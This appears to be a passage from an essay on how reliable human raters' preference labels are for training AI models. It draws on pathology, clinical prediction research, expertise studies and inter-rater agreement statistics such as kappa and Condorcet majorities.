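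The eye-tracking data also help to distinguish not looking at the evidence from not recognising it. In 81 percent of readings, the doctor looked at a region that the specialists had marked as a good example of the correct diagnosis, but many of those readings still ended in a different diagnosis. On slides that doctors rated difficult, their pupils widened after they reached the region if they went on to agree with the consensus, and narrowed if they did not. Brunyé and colleagues treat widening as a sign of focused attention. A resident may thus look at the evidence without registering that it matters, much as a lay rater can read "once a day" in the methotrexate answer without registering its importance.

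The 115 pathologists had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong. Their more confident readings matched the consensus 79 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for their less confident ones. But the more confident readings were so much more common that they produced about seven in ten of the disagreements with the consensus. If a developer asked raters to skip only the questions they felt unsure about, most errors of this kind would remain.

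Other studies also found less agreement on atypia than on invasive cancer. *Lost in digitization*, a systematic review of diagnosis from digital slides, describes a breast cancer study with 94 percent concordance for invasive cancer and 37 percent for atypia. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (Gomes, Porto and colleagues, 2014) compared the original reports on 610 biopsies with a specialist's later review. The specialist confirmed 31 of the 74 cases first reported as atypical ductal hyperplasia, a common form of atypia. These biopsies were probably harder than average, because doctors had sent them for a second opinion. A single specialist's disagreement also doesn't establish who was right.

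### Science questions that outsiders cannot answer

The gap can be much wider between specialists and capable people from outside the field than among pathologists, who all share a basic training. GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, has 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent after discounting errors that the experts identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted access to the web.

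Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent on average. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the outsiders knew about 12 percent of the answers and the specialists about 53 percent. A specialist's label on such a question is therefore much more reliable than an outsider's, but still far from certain.

The GPQA figures are only indirect evidence about raters, because GPQA tests whether people can find an answer, while a preference label only requires them to choose between given answers. Choosing may be easier, because the rater can check a worked solution for mistakes, but a persuasive wrong solution may also mislead the rater.

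The benchmark's GPQA Diamond subset contains 198 questions that two specialists both answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. That selection partly creates the subset's gap between specialists and outsiders, so the gap can't be used to measure expertise. Developers adopted the subset to test language models. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the benchmark came out. By September 2026 the best models scored about 95 percent, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new releases because scores had reached the ceiling (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

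If two models each answer 95 percent of questions correctly, at most one pair of answers in ten contains exactly one correct answer. In nearly all other pairs, both answers are right, and the rater chooses based on clarity or completeness. A non-expert who cannot spot wrong answers may therefore look competent on such a dataset, because few pairs test that ability.

### Empathy in conversation

Expertise is harder to define when judging whether someone was kind. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal difficulty and another offered support. Three experts, a pool of crowdworkers and three language models answered 21 questions, such as how much the supporter gave unsolicited advice or dismissed the other person's emotions.

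The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as much as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The median kappa between experts was 0.58. Experts agreed well on behavior that is clearly visible in the text, such as offering practical advice (0.77), but poorly on whether a response communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29).

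Crowdworkers were less reliable, and the questions they found hard were not consistently the ones experts found hard. Across the 21 questions, agreement between experts had a correlation of only 0.17 with agreement between experts and crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.67 when crowdworkers were replaced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model used in the main comparison. If crowdworkers had judged as experts do but with more random error, they should have come closest to the experts on the questions that experts found clearest. They may have lacked skill, or they may not have paid enough attention, since Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers tend not to read complex guidelines.

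Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the agreement between experts. This does not show that Gemini is a better judge than an expert, because the researchers compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings but compared the experts with one another individually. The median is steadier than any one expert's rating. Agreement with experts is also not the same as accuracy here, because several questions asked whether a response would make the person feel understood or cared for, and the person who received the response can judge that best.

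### Knowing the field and knowing the topic

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared judgments from annotators with general expertise in a field and annotators with expertise in the specific topic. A computer scientist who works on databases, for example, is an expert compared with a crowdworker but may know little about the latest methods in robotics. The annotators ranked long reports that AI research systems had written to answer scientific questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports for coverage, relevance and citation quality, and the researchers checked how often its overall scores agreed with the annotators' preferences.

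In the near-expert condition, four annotators each chose five existing questions within or close to their area. The model judge matched their preferences on 65.0 percent of 60 pairs. In the deep-expert condition, five annotators each wrote five questions on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The judge matched their preferences on only 57.3 percent of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model judge is a better substitute for a general researcher than for someone who knows the topic in depth.

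The samples are too small to support this firmly, with 39 matches out of 60 for the near-experts and 43 out of 75 for the deep experts. Even if every pair were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about 9 points in favor of the deep experts to 24 points in favor of the near-experts. The questions also differed between conditions, and in the deep-expert condition a system called Falcon replaced Elicit, whose reports had regularly caused disagreement between people and the model judge. Replacing Elicit might have been expected to raise agreement in that condition, so it probably doesn't explain the fall.

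Deep experts agreed with the model judge more often than near-experts did when marking irrelevant passages (54.7 percent against 43.3 percent), but less often when judging whether citations fully supported the report's claims (53.3 percent against 63.3 percent). Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature expect more support for a claim.

In a follow-up experiment, annotators saw the model judge's verdict, often with its reasons, on 151 passages where it had disagreed with them about relevance. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. Annotators in both conditions kept their own answer only 15 to 17 percent of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer significantly more often than deep experts, who were more inclined to call the difference subjective.

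The near-experts may have deferred because the judge's reasons taught them something about the topic, in which case switching made their labels more accurate. Or they may have accepted a plausible explanation because they lacked the knowledge to test it. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no independent answer about which passages were relevant. In either case, a near-expert's label after consulting a model is less independent of that model than a deep expert's.

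### More time

Extra time helps when a rater can use it to find relevant information. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* describes an experiment in which people answered clinical questions with three options each. Without a search tool or a time limit, they got 34.0 percent right, about what guessing would give. They then used a search system for medical literature and could change their answers. They got 41.0 percent right under high time pressure, 54.9 percent under medium pressure, and 64.7 percent under low pressure.

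Searching an image takes time too. In CAMELYON16, a 2015–2016 competition, pathologists and computer programs looked for cancer that had spread to lymph nodes in 129 slides. The usual score for this task, AUC, is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen slide with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen slide without it. A perfect reader scores 1 and a guesser 0.5. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* reports an AUC of 0.810 for pathologists with a time limit and 0.966 without one. It counts 12 pathologists in total, and *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* reports that 11 had a time limit, so the higher score seems to come from one person, who may have been unusually good. The best pathologist with a time limit scored 0.884.

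Studies of doctors reading written case descriptions have produced weaker and less consistent results. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which 42 physicians worked faster and less accurately when the researchers made them feel they were falling behind. Two other studies in the review found no loss of accuracy. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, emergency physicians also worked faster under pressure, but how often they considered the expected diagnosis did not change by a statistically significant amount. The study had only a few dozen participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

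The difference probably arises because a written case puts all the evidence on one page, so a doctor who doesn't think of the right disease in the first minute may not think of it in the fifth either. But someone searching the literature or scanning a large slide keeps finding new evidence.

The non-experts in GPQA had time and a search engine but still did little better than chance. In half an hour, any rater can find out that methotrexate is taken weekly, because a reference work states it in one plain sentence, but a non-expert can't learn the chemistry behind a graduate-level problem in that time. Extra time can therefore reduce judging some hard outputs to ordinary fact-checking, but only for raters who would recognise the answer when they found it.

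### What specialists cannot settle

Specialists who read the same slide twice sometimes reach different diagnoses, so lack of knowledge is not the whole problem. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an experiment in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92 percent of invasive cancers and 84 percent of DCIS cases, but for only 53 percent of atypia cases. The 115 practising pathologists had matched the panel on atypia 48 percent of the time. A pathologist could hardly match any panel much more often than that without becoming more consistent.

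In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), 13 breast specialists judged whether atypia was present in ten biopsies that had already divided a local group of pathologists. Overall agreement was 64.1 percent, and the specialists were unanimous on only two cases. Some took a loss of the cells' normal orientation as evidence of atypia, while others took it as evidence against it. Knowing more about how the cells looked would not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about what their appearance meant.

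Agreement rose to 77.2 percent after two meetings, though fewer specialists voted the second time. In one case the majority reversed after discussion, from ten to three for atypia to six to three against it. The two majorities cannot both have been right, and the patients' later outcomes could not be used to tell which was. All ten patients had benign findings at follow-up surgery and a normal mammogram the next year, which is compatible with either diagnosis.

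Raters sometimes disagree because their instructions are vague. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and compared their own answers with those of 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less often than recent models did, but all three groups tended to disagree about the same texts. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, they agreed with one another more. A developer who hired better-qualified raters to apply the original instructions would still have needed to clarify them.

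Two outputs may also be so similar in quality that nobody can reliably rank them. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on 55.3 percent of comparisons between the two highest-ranked systems, and on 73.1 percent of comparisons between the highest-ranked and the lowest. This finding is partly circular because the rankings came from the annotators' own preferences, but it is what one would expect if similar outputs are harder to rank. Hiring more expert annotators would help little when outputs are this close.

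Pathologists disagree about atypia much as labellers disagree about a close pair, but a wrong label can do much more harm. Under British screening guidelines, a woman whose biopsy shows columnar cell changes without atypia returns to routine screening if her scans fit the diagnosis. If the pathologist sees flat epithelial atypia, the woman has a further procedure to remove tissue and, even if it finds no cancer, annual mammograms for five years. Specialists can recognise that a slide is near this boundary and explain the consequences of each label, but a single label is still unreliable because their colleagues, or they themselves a few months later, might well give the other one.

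## When clinical judgment can be relied on

A pathologist can diagnose atypia for decades and seldom find out which borderline diagnoses were right, while other professionals learn within hours whether their judgments were right. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when experience makes a practitioner's judgment accurate, and much of their evidence comes from comparing clinicians with simple formulas.

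### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. In clinical prediction, someone reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a formula or table produces the forecast, so the same facts always give the same result. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study, once they corrected the scoring of one that Meehl had first counted in the clinicians' favor.

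Many of the formulas were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, crime and previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would succeed on parole. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and left a sizable share of cases undecided.

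In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors' predictions of first-year grades with those of a formula that used an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counselors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades as well as the formula did, but were worse at predicting men's.

Among these early studies, the largest gap was in Wittman's 1941 comparison of predictions about how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman's 30-item scale put about 81 percent of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, compared with about 45 percent for the psychiatric staff. The staff also judged the outcomes, which if anything should have helped their own predictions. But many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so the scale still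 relied on clinical judgment and replaced only the last step, combining those impressions into a forecast.

Grove and Meehl also summarized a meta-analysis of 136 studies, covering diagnosis, treatment outcomes, job success, parole violations and bankruptcies. They counted a study for one side only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, for example 60 percent correct against 50. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their training and experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula.

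These results are easy to overstate. In nearly half the studies, the clinicians did about as well as the formula. A clinician who predicts less accurately than a formula can also be much more accurate than a novice. The formulas were often wrong too, because many outcomes were hard to predict by any method.

### Modelling the judge without an answer key

To choose the best weights for a formula, a researcher usually needs to know how past cases turned out. Developers who collect labels on hard outputs generally don't know which output was better. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether anyone could improve a clinician's predictions without knowing how past cases turned out.

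He used judgments from 29 clinical psychologists, who had looked at the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from 11 test scores. He made no use of the patients' diagnoses until the end, when he compared everyone's predictions with them:

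| Source of prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Five test scores, added and subtracted | 0.44 |
| Best linear weighting of the 11 scores | 0.46 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72 percent of the models were still more accurate than the psychologists.

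According to the lens model equation, applying the same weights every time added about 0.07 to the typical psychologist's correlation. But the model also left out whatever the psychologist had picked up beyond a weighted sum of the scores, which lowered the correlation by a little under 0.05, so the net gain was small. Raising the correlation from 0.31 to 0.46 would have required correcting the weights, and Goldberg would have needed the diagnoses to do that.

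Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about their information, a model of their judgments will weight it wrongly too. A reward model likewise copies the weight its raters give to each piece of information, whether or not that weight is correct.

Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments helped more than modelling a typical psychologist's judgments. Modelling the average didn't help further, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

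The diagnoses were an imperfect standard, because hospital staff had made them. Goldberg marks three of the seven patient samples as "uncontaminated", presumably because the staff had not used the personality test in their diagnoses. In those samples, the typical psychologist's judgments had a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.20 with the diagnoses, and the typical model did better in two of the three. The overall figures probably overstate the accuracy of both psychologists and formulas.

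### More information and more confidence

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp tested whether clinicians do better with a fuller file. He gave eight practising clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students a real man's life story in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 questions about the man's behavior and attitudes and stated how confident they were in each answer. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20 percent correct.

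| Material read so far | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Childhood added | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| School and college added | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Army service and later life added | 27.8% | 52.8% |

By the end, the judges expected to get about half of the 25 questions right, but they got just over a quarter right. All the questions concerned one man, who may have been unusually hard to judge, so the exact figures would probably differ for another case.

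*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers an explanation for this kind of result. People's confidence often depends on how coherent their information is, whatever its quality. A longer biography supplies more details that fit the reader's picture of the man, even if none of them helps to answer the questions. A long, coherent answer from a language model could raise a rater's confidence in the same way. Confidence can be informative, since the breast pathologists were right more often when they felt sure, but Oskamp's judges became surer without becoming noticeably more accurate.

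### What clinicians can say in reply

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for sometimes overruling a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a man a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs. Clinicians may know similar facts about their patients.

The logic is sound, but the comparisons suggest that clinicians gain little from it in practice. Most of the studies gave clinicians extra information, which should have led to more than eight wins in 136 if decisive facts were common and clinicians recognised them. They may have treated too many ordinary details as broken legs. The argument is much stronger when an expert can name the fact and explain why it settles the question. A daily dose of methotrexate is a broken leg because it outweighs everything else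 in the answer, and a pharmacist can point to the line that contains it.

Clinicians can also reply that someone has to decide what goes into the formula. This is a good point, and the formulas' defenders accept it. Burgess relied on expert opinion to classify his 21 facts as favorable or unfavorable. Goldberg thought clinicians should look for new cues and better ways of combining them, but leave the combining itself to a formula. Developers could therefore ask specialists what makes an answer dangerous or incomplete, and record their judgments on each point, before asking which answer is better overall. The specialists may still leave something out, and the formula will then omit it every time.

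Another objection is that the comparisons used narrow outcomes. Researchers need something they can score, such as a grade or a return to prison, but a therapist also has to work out what is troubling a patient and what to do about it. Grove and Meehl respond that choosing a treatment always involves a prediction, because the therapist expects it to work better than the alternatives. They are right, but the therapist still lacks a formula for choosing. Kahneman and Klein note that a formula needs a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and an adequate list of variables. All three may be missing for an open-ended answer about a patient's depression, so the results on parole and grades don't show that a formula would judge such an answer better than a psychiatrist would.

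Formulas also outperform clinical judgment less consistently in medical diagnosis. In the few studies that have compared diagnostic rules directly with doctors, the rules were rarely better. Often one method missed fewer cases of disease and the other raised fewer false alarms, so the better choice depended on which mistake did more harm.

### Where expertise develops

By the early 1990s, researchers who studied chess masters and physicists had a high opinion of experts, while those who studied psychologists and stockbrokers had a low one. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that they disagreed largely because they had studied different kinds of work. He found evidence of real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, admissions officers and intelligence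 analysts performed poorly. Shanteau proposed that certain features of a task explain the difference:

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The material stays the same | The material changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behavior |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
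| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks into parts | The problem does not break into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The features tend to occur together, so comparing professions can't show how much each feature matters. For example, a grain inspector's work has almost all the features in the left column, while a psychotherapist's has many of those in the right.

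Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reduced the list to two main conditions. They had expected to disagree about intuition but found that they mostly agreed. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt he had insight into each new candidate. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it, often successfully.

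Their first condition is that the environment contains cues with a stable relationship to what happens next. The outcome can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the same bets remain favorable over time. The second is an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specific conditions.

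Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they look for serious infections. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could recognise an infected baby before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but researchers identified a set of cues by taking them through particular incidents. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses see many babies, and they soon learn from each baby's condition and laboratory results whether their suspicions were right.

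In Goldberg's contrasting example, a psychologist who assesses callers to a suicide prevention center learns only occasionally and unreliably what became of them. If the psychologist sends help and the caller survives, the help may have saved the caller's life, or the caller may never have been in danger. After several years, the psychologist will have had plenty of practice at making these assessments but few chances to correct them.

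People can also learn the wrong lesson from clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, which made him more confident in a skill he didn't have.

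Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal in a profession. A psychotherapist may learn quickly how a patient reacts to a remark but hardly ever learn how the patient is doing ten years later. Success at judging immediate reactions can make the therapist overconfident about long-term outcomes. Practice can correct overconfidence, but *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that this takes a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback, which everyday life rarely provides.

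### Whether rating model outputs teaches skill

Applying Kahneman and Klein's conditions to preference labels is an inference, since they did not write about raters of AI outputs. If the conditions do apply, most rating of hard outputs fails the second one. A rater who prefers the methotrexate answer with the daily dose never finds out what that dose would do, because no patient takes the drug. After a thousand such pairs, the rater will be faster and probably more confident, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be more accurate.

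Developers can also give raters feedback on how often they match their colleagues. This may help if the colleagues are usually right. But eight of ten raters chose the dangerous answer on the methotrexate pair, so the two who noticed the dose would be led to think they had made a mistake. Like the typhoid physician, the raters would be learning from misleading feedback. If the two adjusted to fit in, agreement would rise, and the developer might take that as a sign of improvement.

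Whether the cues stay regular depends on whether they come from the subject or from the model's writing. Methotrexate for arthritis is a weekly drug whichever model writes the answer, and a proof that divides by zero is invalid however well it reads. A rater who learns to look for these errors can keep using that knowledge when the model changes, at least until medical advice changes. A cue from the writing, such as one model's tendency to be vague when it lacks the relevant information, is less stable. Training on labels that penalise vagueness may remove the tendency and leave the errors, and a rater who gets no feedback cannot tell that this has happened.

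Hiring a specialist solves only part of the problem. A rheumatologist gets good practice at treating arthritis by seeing patients again after a few weeks, looking at their blood tests and changing the treatment if it isn't working. When grading a chatbot's reply, the doctor can't examine the user, ask what other drugs they take or see how they interpret the advice. The doctor's knowledge is more reliable for spotting a wrong dose or a missing blood test than for predicting whether a frightened reader will understand the reply, or whether a mention of 12 side effects will lead someone to stop taking a drug they need. A medical qualification alone doesn't show a developer which doctors are better prepared to make these predictions. A doctor who has spent years answering patients' written questions and reading what they write back would be better prepared than an equally knowledgeable colleague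 who hasn't.

### A short program and a twenty-year plan

Suppose two models each write a short function that finds the median of a list. Function A sorts the list and returns the middle item. Function B does the same for lists of odd length, but averages the two middle items for lists of even length. A programmer reads both, picks B, and then tests them. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, function A returns 3 and function B returns 2.5, which is correct, so the programmer learns within seconds that the choice was right.

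This case meets both conditions. A function that ignores lists of even length will fail on them whoever wrote it, so the cue is reliable. Most programmers have also made and fixed many such errors at work, so they start with relevant practice, and a developer could add more by asking raters to predict each test's result before it runs. But the quality of the feedback depends on the tests. If every test used a list of odd length, both functions would pass, and a programmer who had worried about even lists would learn to worry less. Tests also don't measure how easy the code will be to maintain, so a rater who has become very good at spotting bugs may be no better at judging that.

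Suppose two models each write a plan to reduce a country's youth unemployment over the next 20 years. Plan A subsidises apprenticeships and Plan B cuts payroll taxes for young workers. A labour economist reads both and prefers A. The government will adopt one plan at most, so nobody will see how the other would have done. Recessions, new technology and several changes of government will affect the result, which will arrive many years after the economist's label has been used in training. Colleagues and ministers may give the economist quick feedback on earlier plans, but mostly about whether they found the plans convincing.

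More experience would not fix this, because the first condition fails as well. Kahneman and Klein count long-range political forecasts among the tasks where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They cite Philip Tetlock, who followed experts' political and economic forecasts for many years and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-term questions. The success of a 20-year employment plan depends on many of the same events, although past apprenticeship schemes provide some evidence about the early years.

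The economist can still judge parts of the plan. If Plan A budgets $40 million for 50,000 apprenticeships at $8,000 each, the economist can show that it is $360 million short. The economist may also know that a previous subsidy mostly paid employers for apprentices they would have hired anyway. Labels on points like these can be accurate, and a developer could collect them separately. If both plans pass such checks and the economist still prefers A, that preference is an experienced person's hunch about the next 20 years, and experience in this field has had little chance to improve such hunches.

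## What agreement between raters shows

Developers who cannot check a preference label against the right answer can still compare it with a second rater's label, so researchers often cite agreement between raters as evidence that their labels are good. Low agreement limits how accurate the labels can be, but high agreement is harder to interpret because raters can make the same mistake.

### Four statistics

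The simplest statistic is percent agreement, but some of it comes from luck. Two raters who toss coins will agree half the time, and two who call a random 95 percent of answers safe will agree about 90 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o. The chance agreement, p_e, is the agreement we would expect if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A negative kappa means that the raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

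Kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose two raters screen answers for dangerous medical advice. Each is right about 90 percent of the dangerous answers and 90 percent of the safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so they agree on 82 percent of answers however many are dangerous. Their kappa still changes:

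| | Half of answers dangerous | 5% of answers dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Answers each rater flags | 50% | 14% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 76% |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Skilled raters can therefore have a low kappa, but it still reflects a real weakness in their labels. When only 5 percent of answers are dangerous, about two-thirds of each rater's flags are false alarms.

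Labels on pairs mostly avoid this problem. If the developer shows the two answers in random order, raters should pick each position about half the time, so p_e is about 0.5 and kappa is about twice the agreement minus one. Agreement of 70 percent then gives a kappa of about 0.4.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even if each labels only a few items. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) needed this for *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* because each of their 1,038 doctors diagnosed at most two of nine written cases. The doctors chose from 30 diagnoses. Two doctors would have matched about 13 percent of the time by chance and actually matched about 55 percent, for an alpha of 0.48. The same 55 percent on a balanced choice between two answers would give an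 alpha of only about 0.10.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. If differences between the answers contribute a variance of 1 and the raters contribute 3, the ICC is 0.25. Adding some terrible answers and some excellent ones might raise the answers' contribution to 9, and the ICC would then be 0.75 with the same raters.

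### From agreement to accuracy

Under strict assumptions, agreement reveals accuracy. Suppose two raters compare pairs in which one answer is better and is equally likely to appear first or second. Each rater picks the better answer with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so agreement A is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

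Agreement of 70 percent then implies accuracy of about 82 percent. The equation also has a second solution, about 18 percent. As with GLAD, only the assumption that raters do better than chance rules it out.

We can still draw a weaker conclusion without assuming independence. When two raters disagree about which answer is better, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 percent of pairs, at least 15 percent of their labels are wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85 percent. It could be as low as 15 percent if they are both wrong on every pair where they agree.

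Shared mistakes are likely when raters rely on surface features. Suppose the worse answer in every pair is much more polished, and each rater picks the better one with probability 0.14. (The two-term model gives this probability when a = 0.2 and g = 2.) Both raters are right on 2 percent of pairs and both are wrong on 74 percent, so they agree on 76 percent. A researcher who applied the formula would conclude that the raters were 86 percent accurate.

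A real dataset would probably mix misleading pairs with ordinary ones. If polish misleads the raters in this way on a fifth of the pairs, and they are right 86 percent of the time on the others, agreement is still 76 percent but accuracy is 72 percent. Even if the raters choose independently on each pair, their mistakes are concentrated on the misleading pairs, which the formula does not account for. Adding more raters would not reveal the problem, because votes would split roughly 86 to 14 on every pair, misleading or not.

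### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. If each voter is right more than half the time and they err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less accurate:

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
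|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Labels can be useful even when raters rarely agree beyond chance. Two raters who are each 60 percent accurate agree only 52 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.04, yet a panel of eleven such raters is fairly accurate. The raters misled by polish have a much higher kappa of 0.52, but a panel of eleven of them would almost always choose the worse answer. A developer who chose between these two sets of labels by kappa would therefore keep the less accurate set.

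In the mixed dataset, where polish misleads raters on a fifth of the pairs, a panel of eleven would be right on about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 72 percent for a single rater. Enlarging the panel further would barely help, because voting corrects raters' occasional slips on ordinary pairs but confirms the mistakes they share on the misleading ones. Those mistakes would also look trustworthy, because the votes for them would be as lopsided as the votes for correct answers.

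### Agreement in preference data

Early RLHF projects reported moderate agreement. Besides the 72.6 percent among the raters who trained InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found 77.3 percent among a separate group whose labels they did not use for training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that their crowdworkers agreed with the company's own researchers about 63 percent of the time. If each pair had one better answer, shown in random order, these rates would imply the following:

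| Labels | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy if mistakes are independent | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers and researchers | 63% | 0.26 | 75% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, training raters | 72.6% | 0.45 | 84% | 86% |
| InstructGPT, separate raters | 77.3% | 0.55 | 87% | 89% |

The accuracy figures for Anthropic's labels also assume that crowdworkers and researchers were equally accurate, which is doubtful. InstructGPT's separate group of raters had not taken the screening test that the training raters passed, yet they agreed with one another more often than the training raters did. The difference is small, but it would be odd to conclude that screening made the raters less accurate.

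Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, cite a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers. In their own study, three psychiatrists scored 360 model responses to mental health prompts, and the ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities they rated. On one quality, alpha was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have by assigning the same scores at random.

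An agreement rate also depends on which pairs the developer chose. Raters tend to agree less on close pairs, as they did with the research reports in the study by Hwang and colleagues. Removing such pairs from a dataset would therefore raise agreement without improving how well raters judge the remaining pairs.

### Reliable and invalid diagnoses

Psychiatrists have worried about agreement between raters for longer than AI developers have. Around 1970, American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones did. The American Psychiatric Association responded by adding explicit criteria to its manual, the DSM, so that clinicians who saw the same symptoms would reach the same diagnosis.

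Before the fifth edition appeared, researchers tested its criteria at 11 academic centers. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports these kappas for adults, pooled across centers where more than one tested the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 |
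| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 |

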